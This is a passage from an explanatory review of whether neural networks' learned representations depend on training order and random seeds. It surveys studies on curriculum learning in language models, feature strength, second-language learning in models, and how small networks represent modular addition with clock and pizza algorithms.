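Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, give some idea of how much networks can differ by chance alone. They trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, changing one source at a time. On CIFAR-10, networks with different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images. When they instead changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could store, the networks disagreed on 10.6%.

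On MNIST, the networks that Summers and Dinneen trained from different starting weights disagreed on 0.54% of images. Each got about 0.9% wrong, so they must have shared most of their mistakes. The pairs with opposite histories disagreed five times as often and shared few mistakes, which suggests that order had an effect beyond chance.

That comparison is only rough, because the two studies used different networks and training methods. Mutlu used a learning rate so high that some of the LeakyReLU networks broke down numerically. Such unstable training might also make two networks with the same history disagree more than usual.

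The test with new classifiers provides better evidence of an effect of order. When results were averaged over five repetitions with 50 examples of each digit, the classifiers did better on the network that had learned 0 to 4 first in 15 of the 20 pairs. This is fairly good evidence of a consistent effect, but the effect is small. The average advantage was only half a percentage point, and it had almost disappeared by 500 examples. The history score shows a larger difference but cannot show how much of it comes from order.

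The networks were also small, with about 420,000 weights, and they learned an easy task. Many different representations are good enough to classify 98% of these digits correctly, so training can reach that accuracy without greatly changing the representation a network already has. A harder task might leave fewer acceptable representations and make the networks more alike, or it might have more distinct solutions for them to get stuck in. These experiments can't show which is more likely.

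### Traces that separate runs have in common

Another way to rule out chance is to check whether separate runs with the same history resemble one another. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning*, using four kinds of image network, all pretrained on ImageNet. In one experiment they taught a network to recognise deer and frogs, then copied it. One copy learned trucks and ships, and the other learned horses and aeroplanes. Both copies then learned birds and cars, followed by cats and dogs, from the same images in the same order.

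Deng and colleagues tracked how the networks' representations of deer and frog images moved as the networks learned each new task. Each representation is a list of up to 1,024 numbers, so it can move in many directions. They picked out the 8 to 24 directions that best captured the movement during the second task in six runs of each history. They then measured how much of the later movement in six other runs was along these directions.

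During later training, networks tended to move more along the directions typical of their own history than along those typical of the other history. In one network, 26.9% of the movement during the first shared task was along its own history's directions and 22.9% was along the other's. On average, the share was larger for a network's own history in all four kinds of network, both histories and two sets of photographs. The directions came from separate runs, so an accident in a single run could not have produced this result.

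The preference seems to fade, though. In the experiment with two shared tasks, the average advantage fell from 4.6 percentage points during the first task to 1.8 during the second, and it fell in every network and for both histories. Deng and colleagues did not train the networks long enough to tell whether it would disappear. The two copies had also learned about different things, so the result shows a lasting effect of what they learned early, not of order alone.

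Networks learned a new task more slowly when the researchers penalised movement along the directions typical of early learning than when they penalised movement along comparable random directions. Early lessons may therefore affect how easily a network learns later ones, even if its representations keep changing.

Training order can be detected in language models too. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a language model further in six stages, then recorded its internal activity on test prompts related to each stage. The average activity for each of the six stages lay along a straight line, in training order. But a model can retain information about when it learned something without having learned a different concept.

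### Features learned first take up more of a representation

CKA gives a single number for how much two networks differ, but it doesn't show which features account for the difference. Earlier work by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, looked at individual features. They trained networks to output several unrelated features of the same input until the networks were almost always right about each one, then measured how strongly the networks represented each feature.

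Their measure is the share of the variation in a layer's activity that a feature explains. For each feature, they predicted the activity of every unit from the feature's value alone, and compared the prediction with the real activity:

share explained = 1 − (variation that the prediction misses) / (total variation)

Suppose a layer has two units. One outputs 3 or −3 depending on an object's colour, and the other outputs 1 or −1 depending on its shape. Each unit's variation is the square of its output, 9 for colour and 1 for shape, so colour explains 90% of the total and shape explains 10%. Yet both features are fully present, since the sign of the first unit always identifies the colour and the sign of the second always identifies the shape.

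In the simplest experiment, each input was a string of ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value at one position. The hard feature was whether four other positions contained an odd number of ones. A network needs all four positions to work this out, because changing any one of them reverses the answer.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the networks learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but eventually computed both perfectly on new inputs. The easy feature still explained over 50% of the variation in the last layer before the output, while the hard feature explained only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard one.

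The easy feature could be stronger because it is easy or because the network learns it first. To separate these explanations, Lampinen and colleagues taught some networks the hard feature first and added the easy one later. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature soon overtook the hard one and stayed ahead. Teaching the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

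Part of the remaining gap came from the way the researchers measured the hard feature. A network can compute it through several different intermediate steps, and the original measure does not count the activity devoted to those steps. The researchers therefore also measured how much variation all combinations of the four positions explained. When the networks learned both features together, a large gap remained even on this broader measure. When they learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variation than the easy one.

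In this experiment, too, all the networks finished with the same phase, training on both features. Averaged over ten random seeds, the results show an effect in a predictable direction. However, the networks that learned the hard feature first also had extra training on it, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of order.

### When the first feature does not win

The researchers found that order had a weaker effect in transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They trained small transformers to report features of strings of letters, adding one feature at a time. In the part that reads the input, the ranking of the features by strength changed little after the network had learned the first few. In the part that produces the answers, early features had less of an advantage, and their strength rose and fell as the network learned new ones.

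How strongly a network represented a feature also depended on factors other than when it learned the feature. Transformers that output several features in sequence represented the earlier ones more strongly. In experiments with simple English sentences, the part of the model that produces answers represented the identity of the noun in a certain role more strongly than whether that noun was singular or plural. Lampinen and colleagues think this is because there are many possible nouns but only two answers about number.

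In image networks, the feature learned first did not always end up the most strongly represented. The researchers trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, and all of them learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Ordinary convolutional networks also represented colour most strongly. But in residual networks, which have extra connections that let signals skip layers, colour was strongest only briefly before shape replaced it. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and reduced the possible answers to two for each feature, the residual networks again represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

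So learning a feature early gives it an advantage that other conditions can outweigh. The vision experiments are weaker evidence about order than the experiment with ones and zeros, because they did not change which feature the networks learned first.

### A weak feature can still be present

A network may represent a feature weakly and still use it without error. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by shifting the activity inside a trained network in the direction associated with the hard feature. The network's answers about that feature reversed, while its answers about the easy one stayed the same. The hard feature took a smaller shift to reverse than the easy one, because the network represented its two values closer together.

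This makes it harder to interpret a difference between two networks. If two networks both compute the easy feature and the hard feature but learned them in opposite orders, their similarity score may be low, because such scores depend mostly on the features that vary most. Yet each network can draw every distinction the other can, so they have converged in the concepts they can express, though not in the geometry of their representations. The same might be true of the networks trained on digits. The new classifiers showed that both networks in a pair could tell the ten digits apart, but not whether they used the same features.

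Similarity scores can also mislead in the other direction. In one comparison, networks that computed the same kind of hard feature scored as less similar to one another than to networks that computed only easy features. A high score may therefore mean that two networks share their strongest features, but it gives little information about the weaker ones they also rely on.

A feature's strength can still affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the representations of networks that already computed both features. Either feature could predict the new label equally reliably. When both were highly reliable, the classifiers depended mostly on the easy feature, which was the stronger one. If learning a feature first makes it stronger, training order could affect later learning in the same way, even when networks have learned all the same features. But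 the researchers did not test this directly, because they did not compare classifiers built on networks trained in different orders.

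## Whether the order of text changes what a language model learns

Children hear simpler sentences than adults do, and they remember less of each one. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this helps them learn grammar. *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) tested the idea on a small recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and uses its previous activity as a memory. The network had to predict each next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. In a sentence like "the boys who chase the dog run", it has to retain "boys" to predict "run" instead of "runs".

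Elman's network failed when it trained on the full mix of simple and complex sentences from the start. It succeeded when he began with only simple sentences and added complex ones in stages. It also succeeded when he kept the full mix but wiped the network's memory every few words, then gradually lengthened the time between wipes. With a short memory, the network could learn only from short stretches of text, so it picked up the simple patterns first. Elman concluded that a child's limitations might be necessary for learning something as complex as language.

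Rohde and Plaut (1999) trained similar networks on similar grammars and found that they learned at least as well from the full mix of sentences as from starting with simple ones. They also made the language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, so that dogs could bark but boys could not. The more restrictions they added, the better it was to start with complex sentences. The restrictions help because they give the network clues about which words belong together, even when a clause separates them.

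Rohde and Plaut traced the disagreement mainly to the starting weights. Elman's were extremely close to zero. The error signal that trains a network to use its memory passes back through those weights, so tiny weights make the signal tiny too. With larger starting weights, the network could learn from the full mix. Starting small may therefore have only compensated for Elman's poor choice of starting weights, in which case his result is weak evidence about language learners in general.

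Later experiments used real speech to children. In *Order matters*, Huebner and Willits trained recurrent networks on five million words of it. Networks that received the speech in the order children hear it were better at grouping words by meaning, but not by grammatical type. In *Functional category induction with theory-neutral cognitive biases*, Marcheva, Biberauer and Sun used a simpler statistical model to sort items like "the" and "-ing" into grammatical categories. Presenting the examples in the order in which children start to use these items lowered the model's accuracy from 32.1% to 30.8%. Giving the model one example of each category raised its accuracy to 57.1%, and the child-like order then helped slightly, raising it to 59.9%.

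### Sorting the text for larger models

Modern language models also learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most of their training is pretraining, in which the model usually goes through a very large collection of text once, in random order.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. They cut the text into blocks of 2,048 tokens and sorted the blocks by the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. Every order contained the same blocks. For the largest model, they compared only random order and sorting by verb variety.

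For the first 60 billion tokens, the different text orders gave similar results. After that, small models trained on text in random order got worse, while those trained on sorted text declined less. The last layer of a small model turns a fairly short list of numbers into probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, and late in training it can degenerate until a few patterns dominate it. Sorting the text seemed to prevent this in models with up to 160 million weights. At 410 million weights, there was little degeneration to prevent, and the differences between orders nearly disappeared.

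The benefit would not have appeared in a shorter experiment and would barely have appeared in a larger model. The direction of sorting also mattered. A small model lost much of its accuracy advantage when Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb order.

Some effects on particular skills were large. On average, the verb order improved accuracy by about 9 percentage points on one type of question with words like "who" or "what", though not in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy by about 14 points on phrases like "at least five". But sorting also changed the order of topics. The frequency order put a lot of computer code early and general web pages late, so these effects may have more to do with topics than with difficulty. Much of the text with low scores was code or tables, which are unlike the language children first learn from.

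In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens, using six measures of difficulty. They report that easy-to-hard ordering can make training more efficient and recommend it as a warm-up. This gain in speed doesn't show whether the models would end up different after the much longer training that Elgaar and Amiri used.

### When late text counts for less

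Developers normally reduce the learning rate during pretraining, which changes how much the later text can affect a model. A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose each example has a target, and the model moves its weight a fraction r of the way towards it:

new weight = old weight + r × (target − old weight)

An example's influence on the final weight is its own r, reduced by every later step. If r is always 1/2, the first of three examples has a final influence of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125. The table compares three schedules.

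| Values of r | Influence of first example | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/2, 1/5, 1/10 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The last of the three examples counts most when the learning rate is constant, and the first counts most when the rate declines most steeply. Under the middle schedule, all three count equally, so their order makes no difference.

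Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, sorted from lowest to highest quality. Sorting worked much better than shuffling when the learning rate stayed constant. Its advantage shrank when the rate declined as usual, because the model could barely change by the time it reached the best text. With a gentler decline and averaging of the last few saved versions of the model, sorting gave an average benchmark score 1.64% higher than shuffling did.

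The best order can depend on how the learning rate changes during training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes over 250 training runs on this question. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million weights was trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, the model predicted mathematical text better if the mathematics came early, mixed with web pages, but when the rate was constant, it did better if all the mathematics came at the end.

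Models did best when the learning rate stayed high after the mathematics text began and fell only near the end of training. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, including some with a 3-billion-weight model of a different design.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar result for carefully selected text. Adding more of it in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but made the model slightly worse when the learning rate had already been falling for a long time. The report's explanation, so far untested, is that the model needs time to adjust to the new mix and the learning rate was too low for that.

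Developers can also check which part of the training text a finished model retained best. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes running the model over its training text again, in the original order, and measuring its error on each part. The error is sometimes lowest on text from well before the end of training. When the researchers trained new models with high-quality text in different tenths of the run, placing it where this error had been lowest worked best. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that when the learning rate falls steadily to zero, models best retain text from slightly before the final stretch of training.

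These order effects are real and matter to anyone paying for a training run, but they are weaker evidence that order changes a model's concepts. In the model with one weight, changing the order has exactly the same effect as weighting the examples differently. A large network isn't that simple, but much of the effect here could also come from some text counting for more, without any early structure blocking a later one.

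### Learning a second language late

People usually learn a second language less well if they start after childhood, and adults who emigrate rarely forget their first. Some researchers think that both follow from learning itself, because experience makes any learner harder to change. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, using two kinds of language model, each with about 130 million weights. Some models learned German or Finnish first and then English, while others alternated between the two languages from the start. Every model trained on 600 million tokens of each of its languages, six times over.

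Unlike people, models trained on English late learned it as well as models trained on it from the beginning, or slightly better. Also unlike people, they forgot nearly all of their first language. Extending the training to 48 passes through the text in each language still produced no critical period. Training on English last may have helped these models, but people who emigrate also encounter their new language last.

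The researchers could produce both patterns by making the models less changeable:

total loss = error on English + λ × penalty

The penalty grows as the weights move away from their values after training on the first language. It is larger for weights with more Fisher information, the quantity Achille and colleagues measured in image networks. With the penalty, models kept much of their first language but learned English worse, and raising λ, which controls the penalty's strength, increased both effects. So a loss of flexibility would be enough to explain the human patterns, but ordinary training did not cause such a loss in these models.

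Salhan, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *Beetle*, trained 285 bilingual models, all with English as the second language. After 100 million tokens, models that had read equal amounts of both languages throughout scored 61.6% on English grammar, where guessing gives 50%. Models on the next best schedule scored 56.3%, but only 20% of their text was English, so the gap may reflect the amount of English as well as the order.

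Comparing the other schedules is more informative. The one that scored 56.3% included English in bursts from the beginning, while two that introduced it only halfway through scored lower on average, even though English made up more of their text (25% and about 33%). This suggests that an early start helps, at least with so little training. A falling learning rate could be part of the reason, since it would reduce the effect of English introduced late. The best schedule for grammar was not the best on every measure, since models given English later often predicted more accurately how long Dutch, German and Chinese speakers look at each word when they read English.

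#### A forgotten language

Tests can miss what remains of a first language, as the studies of adopted children showed. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated adoption with speech-recognition networks. One network trained on German for 8,400 updates, then only on French. After 4,000 updates on French, its accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, about what it would get by ignoring the sound. Its accuracy on French eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French.

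The early training in German still made the language faster to relearn. When the researchers retrained the "adopted" networks on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that had never been trained on it. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had switched from English to French, so the advantage did not come just from having changed languages before.

Most of this advantage came from the lowest layers, which process audio before the network represents it as anything like the speech sounds "b" or "p". Replacing those layers with layers from a French-only network reduced the advantage more than replacing higher layers did. The networks' similarity to German-only networks stopped falling after about 15,000 training updates on French and stayed slightly above the level for networks that had never been trained on German. Much of that similarity came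 from features that German shares with English, since networks that had started with English showed almost as much.

The learning rate did not fall during this training, so a falling rate cannot explain why the traces survived. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that the lowest layers are hard to change because later layers depend on them. Constantinescu and colleagues found forgetting, but they tested how well a model still knew its first language, not how quickly it could relearn it, so the two results are compatible. In both experiments, training on another language first did little or no harm to the final score on the second.

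### A record of when the model learned a fact

In the six-stage experiment from *Fresh in memory*, each stage taught the language model facts about a different set of people under invented names. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a name came from the first stage or the last. The classifier was right about 90% of the time, even for names it had not seen before.

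To see whether the record would fade, the researchers mixed all six sets and trained the model on them 30 more times, after originally training on each set five times. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63% early in this phase and then stayed roughly level, above the 50% expected from guessing. It probably stayed there because nothing in the mixed training penalised the old distinction, just as more training on lesson B alone left the two-weight learners different. Training on one set again moved its names to the "most recent" end, so the record mostly reflects the latest exposure rather than the first.

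### Fifty runs with different seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares language models across random seeds, which the experiment with handwritten digits did not do. It covers ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same 300-billion-token collection but had its own random seed.

Accuracy was very consistent across runs on the benchmarks where the models could beat chance. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size. Their loss jumped during training and their accuracy fell. Statistics of their weights had started to differ from those of the other runs well before their scores did. The seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the text, so the experiment cannot show which caused the outliers.

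The late drop in small models' performance also appeared across seeds, so the decline Elgaar and Amiri saw under random order is less likely to have come from one bad shuffle.

Runs with similar scores still gave different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

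On two sets of science questions, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. κ had been higher, at about 0.7, after 1,000 of the 143,000 updates, when the models knew very little. The researchers suspect that the models all began with the same wrong answers. Agreement then fell as the models improved, and it changed little after about update 10,000.

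The internal representations looked more stable. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of information from them, such as parts of speech and the topic of a text. Within each model size, the results were similar for every seed. But as with the digit networks, similar results do not show that the runs organised the information in the same way.

### Networks learn the same examples first

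Networks with different seeds also tend to learn examples in the same order. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained many copies of a network with different starting weights and differently shuffled data, and calculated what share of the copies got each example right at each point in training.

If 27 networks each classified 60% of images correctly and learned independently, about 16 of them would classify a typical image correctly. But in the experiment, each image was classified correctly by either nearly all the networks or almost none. As training continued, the networks classified more images correctly, and they all learned a given image at about the same time.

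The pattern held in every real image dataset the researchers tried and in a set of 39,000 programming questions. It also held when the networks trained on different samples from the same dataset. Networks of different designs followed a similar order too, and the stronger ones learned what the weaker ones had learned before learning more.

However, networks learned some artificial image sets successfully but in a different order each time, and they had no common order when the labels were random. A learning method that combines many simple classifiers also learned real images in an order quite unlike that of neural networks. The shared order therefore depends on the combination of natural data and neural networks, not just on some examples being easier for every learner.

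More recent studies of language models find shared stages, though they don't track individual examples. van der Wal and colleagues found that most runs passed through the same sequence of stages, whatever the seed, and that the timing resembled earlier results for other kinds of language model. Elgaar and Amiri found a common sequence even when the text was sorted. Sorting changed how long the smallest models spent in each stage, but not the order of the stages. Both studies defined the stages coarsely, by grouping statistics of the weights into five states, so two models could pass through the same five while learning different things in each.

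### Agreement between models that took the same route

If separately trained networks learn things in much the same order, that may be part of why they end up alike, so their agreement can't show that the order was irrelevant. In the example with three lessons, two learners who both took the lessons in the order B, A, C would agree perfectly, but comparing only those two wouldn't reveal that the order A, B, C leads to a different result.

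Shuffling the data with a new seed barely changes the route in this sense. Each update in the fifty runs used 1,024 stretches of text. If a tenth of all the stretches came from scientific papers, they would make up between about 8% and 12% of nearly every update under random sampling. At any given moment, two shuffles supply different sentences but almost the same mix of text. Easy and hard material is available throughout, so each network can learn the easy material first, whatever the seed.

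This weakens one argument for convergence but does not refute convergence itself. The shared route may come from regularities in the data that any similar learner would find first, which would fit the natural abstraction hypothesis well. In that case, a learner forced onto another route might also end up with different concepts, and comparing models trained from different random seeds cannot rule that out.

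Sorted text is a better test because it forces models onto different routes. Elgaar and Amiri's results favour convergence, at least in accuracy and for models with 410 million weights or more, though even these models are tiny by current standards. But the fifty runs show that models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree on more than a third of the questions. A stronger test would compare individual answers to see whether a model trained on sorted text agrees with one trained on shuffled text as often as two models trained on shuffled text agree with each other.

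## Networks that learn the same arithmetic in different ways

Nobody can yet determine exactly how a language model answers a question, so researchers have to compare models by their test scores. Small networks that learn modular addition are easier to analyze. In modular addition, sums start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

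The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that it represents a quantity. It usually learns a list of values for each symbol, called an embedding. Researchers train it on some pairs of numbers with their answers and test it on other pairs.

### Numbers as angles

Trained networks often arrange the numbers around a circle. With a modulus of 12 and steps of 30 degrees, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding the angles gives 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

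Steps of 150 degrees also work. After removing full turns, 10 lands at 60 degrees and 3 at 90. The sum is 150 degrees, which is again the position of 1. The frequency is the number of full turns from 0 to 12, so it is 1 for the first circle and 5 for the second.

The network gives every candidate answer c a score:

score = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

The right answer scores 1 at both frequency 1 and frequency 5. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87 at frequency 1, so a small error could make the network choose one of them, but at frequency 5 they score −0.87. If the network adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1. This is why networks usually combine several frequencies.

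When the modulus is a prime number such as 59, all the frequencies are equally good for the task, because relabelling the numbers turns any one into any other. Which frequencies a network uses must therefore depend on its history.

### Which frequencies a network picks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Their main task was to combine two reshufflings of five items into one. They found that networks turned each reshuffling into a small table of numbers and multiplied the tables, much as a network doing modular addition combines rotations. Several kinds of table work, so networks can differ in which they use, just as networks doing modular addition can differ in which frequencies they use.

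Chughtai and his co-workers trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Most networks used two kinds of table and some used more. The selection varied from run to run, but two kinds turned up most often and one never did. Chughtai's team calls this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a family of methods but differ in which ones they use.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how starting weights can determine which frequency each unit comes to use. Each unit begins with a random mixture of all frequencies, which grow at different rates until one dominates. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and if its waves in the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are better aligned. The proof covers a simplified network that learns from every possible sum at once, so the examples have no order and only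 the starting weights matter.

In their experiments, the modulus was 23 and the network's 512 units together covered all 11 possible frequencies, so chance decided only which unit had which frequency. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks that learn their own embeddings or have more layers use far fewer frequencies. In those networks, chance can also affect which frequencies are present.

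### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also differ in what they do with the circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe two procedures that networks use to add modulo 59.

The clock procedure adds the angles, as in the example above. This requires the network to multiply values from the two inputs, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Transformers can do this with attention, which controls how much information each position in the input takes from the others.

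The pizza procedure averages the two points instead. On the twelve-hour circle, the midpoint between 0 and 1 lies at 15 degrees. The midpoint between 5 and 8 lies directly opposite, at 195 degrees, and the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees but closer to the centre. All three pairs add up to 1 on this circle, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

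This procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The formula for the score shows the weakness:

pizza score = |cos(half the angle between a and b)| × clock score

The extra factor is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. A pizza network compensates for small factors by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and his co-workers kept only the three main circles of each network, the clock network still got every sum right and the pizza network got 91.4% right. With a single circle, the pizza network got 32.8% right.

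The design of the network largely determined which procedure it learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock procedure, and those with attention fixed at a constant value tended to learn the pizza procedure. Gradually turning attention up produced a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock. The two methods do differ, but the difference is weak evidence of path dependence because the networks were built differently.

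Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, and only 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers did. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a twisted curve. Zhong and colleagues left the methods these networks used for later study.

### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all carry out a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows the answer to 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second narrows it to 1, 5 or 9, so the answer must be 1.

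A prime modulus has no such exact division, so on this account networks use an approximate one. Each unit responds to a cluster of numbers close together on its circle. At frequency 1, the neighbours of 1 are 0 and 2, while at frequency 5 they are 6 and 8. The clusters {0, 1, 2} and {6, 1, 8} share only the number 1.

The theory predicts that a network needs few frequencies, and that the number grows as the logarithm of the modulus. Trained networks with learned embeddings followed this pattern. When the modulus was 66, which can be divided into equal groups, they also tended to use frequencies that give exact groups.

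The algorithm unifies the procedures partly by leaving out what made them different. It specifies that the network combines clusters from several frequencies, but not whether the network finds those clusters by multiplying or averaging. It still makes a prediction about the number of frequencies. But one-layer networks with fixed inputs learn a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, far more than they need, and McCracken and co-workers do not know why.

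McCracken and co-workers also cite Stander and co-workers (2024), who challenged Chughtai's account. Stander's team examined networks trained to combine reshufflings under the same conditions and found that the networks sorted the reshufflings into groups instead of multiplying tables. McCracken and co-workers see this as support for their own theory, since those groups are exact versions of the clusters in their theory. So researchers can disagree about the algorithm even in a tiny network whose every weight they can inspect.

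Much the same group followed up with *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which examined all the units with the same frequency together, across hundreds of networks. In the first layer of units after attention, networks thought to use the clock procedure and those thought to use the pizza procedure both arranged pairs of numbers in a flat disc, as the pizza procedure would. This was true even of the trained networks that Zhong's group had published as examples of each. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock procedure does not arise naturally.

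A different design, which keeps the two inputs separate instead of adding or averaging them, produced a doughnut shape. The disc is a flattened doughnut, so the researchers count even these networks as related.

Their result doesn't remove every difference that Zhong's group found. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs in the original pizza network, but much less in the clock network. Two networks could start from the same disc and still process it differently.

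### Did the networks converge?

The answer depends on what one compares:

| What one compares | Do separately trained networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers to sums | Yes, once they have learned the task |
| Which unit has which frequency | No, this depends on the starting weights |
| The set of frequencies | Yes in wide one-layer networks with fixed inputs, often not in others |
| Clock or pizza | Zhong's group finds two procedures, Moisescu-Pareja's finds one shared geometry |
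| Combining clusters from several frequencies | Yes, according to McCracken's group |

The level in the first row is enough to predict a working network's answers. Predicting which sums it will get wrong after damage requires more detail, because removing circles hurts a pizza network most on numbers that are far apart.

Similarity scores can miss agreement that is obvious at a more abstract level. If one network used only frequency 1 and another only frequency 5, the CKA between their circles would be exactly zero, even though both networks would be adding angles. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, they could still count as having the same concept.

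### Changing only the order

LeDoux's experiment from the opening section tested whether the order of training examples can determine which frequency a network uses. The modulus was 9,973, and the training set had 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs, or 0.3%. Four small transformers started with identical weights and trained on the same pairs in different orders.

| Order of the examples | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
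|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder when divided by 99, same order every pass | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| One random shuffle, repeated every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| New shuffle every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the answer, same order every pass | 0.01% after 5,000 passes |

Random guessing would be right 0.01% of the time. The network whose training pairs were reshuffled on every pass memorised them, but the network trained on pairs sorted by answer failed to memorise even its training pairs. A fixed order is therefore not enough by itself.

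Sorting by remainders puts numbers that are 99 apart next to each other. The network trained in this order developed a main frequency of 101 by the third pass. At that frequency, a step of 99 is 99 × 101 / 9,973, or about 1.003 turns, so consecutive numbers in training land at almost the same place on the circle. Dividing 9,973 by the spacing and rounding gives the predicted frequency. LeDoux also tried spacings of 50 and 150, and the networks developed the predicted frequencies of 199 and 66.

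LeDoux repeated the run with a spacing of 99 using six seeds, to separate the effect of order from chance. Each seed changed the starting weights and the sample of training pairs. The main frequency was 101 every time, although one network stalled at 20–25% accuracy. So the frequency changed with the order but not with the seed.

The evidence is weaker for the repeated random shuffle. That network first settled on a frequency of 2,205, which LeDoux attributes to accidental patterns in the shuffle. But the seed determined both the shuffle and the starting weights. A better test would use one shuffle with many different starting weights.

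### How one update changes the next

LeDoux's explanation starts from the fact that each update moves the weights, which changes the gradient for the next batch of examples. If batch A comes before batch B, then approximately:

gradient for B after A = gradient for B before A − r × H × gradient for A

Here r is the learning rate and H is the curvature of B's error, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move.

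For example, a single weight w starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. A's error is (w − 1)² and B's is (w − 3)². At the start, A's gradient is −2, B's gradient is −6, and B's curvature is 2. Learning A moves the weight to 0.2 and changes B's gradient to −6 − 0.1 × 2 × (−2) = −5.6. Learning B then moves the weight to 0.76. Learning B first and then A moves it to 0.68.

These small effects point in different directions and mostly cancel out if the order changes on every pass, but they can add up if it stays the same. A hundred equal pushes in one direction move the weights 100 steps, while a hundred in random directions typically move them about 10. LeDoux argues that a fixed order can in this way push a network towards a particular frequency before its representation has formed.

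LeDoux measured the effect by comparing the average gradient over a pass with the average from three reshuffled passes that began at the same weights. By this measure, 83–89% of the gradient was not shared by the reshuffled passes, whichever order the network used. This share was just as large in the network that failed to generalise, so its size alone does not show that the network learned anything from the order.

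LeDoux also estimated the correction term in the formula directly. In the three networks that learned their training pairs, it was 30 to 55 times as large as the gradient. The formula assumes small changes, so it may not be reliable here. Compared with these gradient measurements, the frequencies predicted from the spacing are much stronger evidence that order mattered.

### Before applying the result to other networks

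The most important thing to check is whether the shuffled network's failure is typical. LeDoux trained that network with only one seed, and networks on this task sometimes generalise long after they have memorised their training data (grokking).

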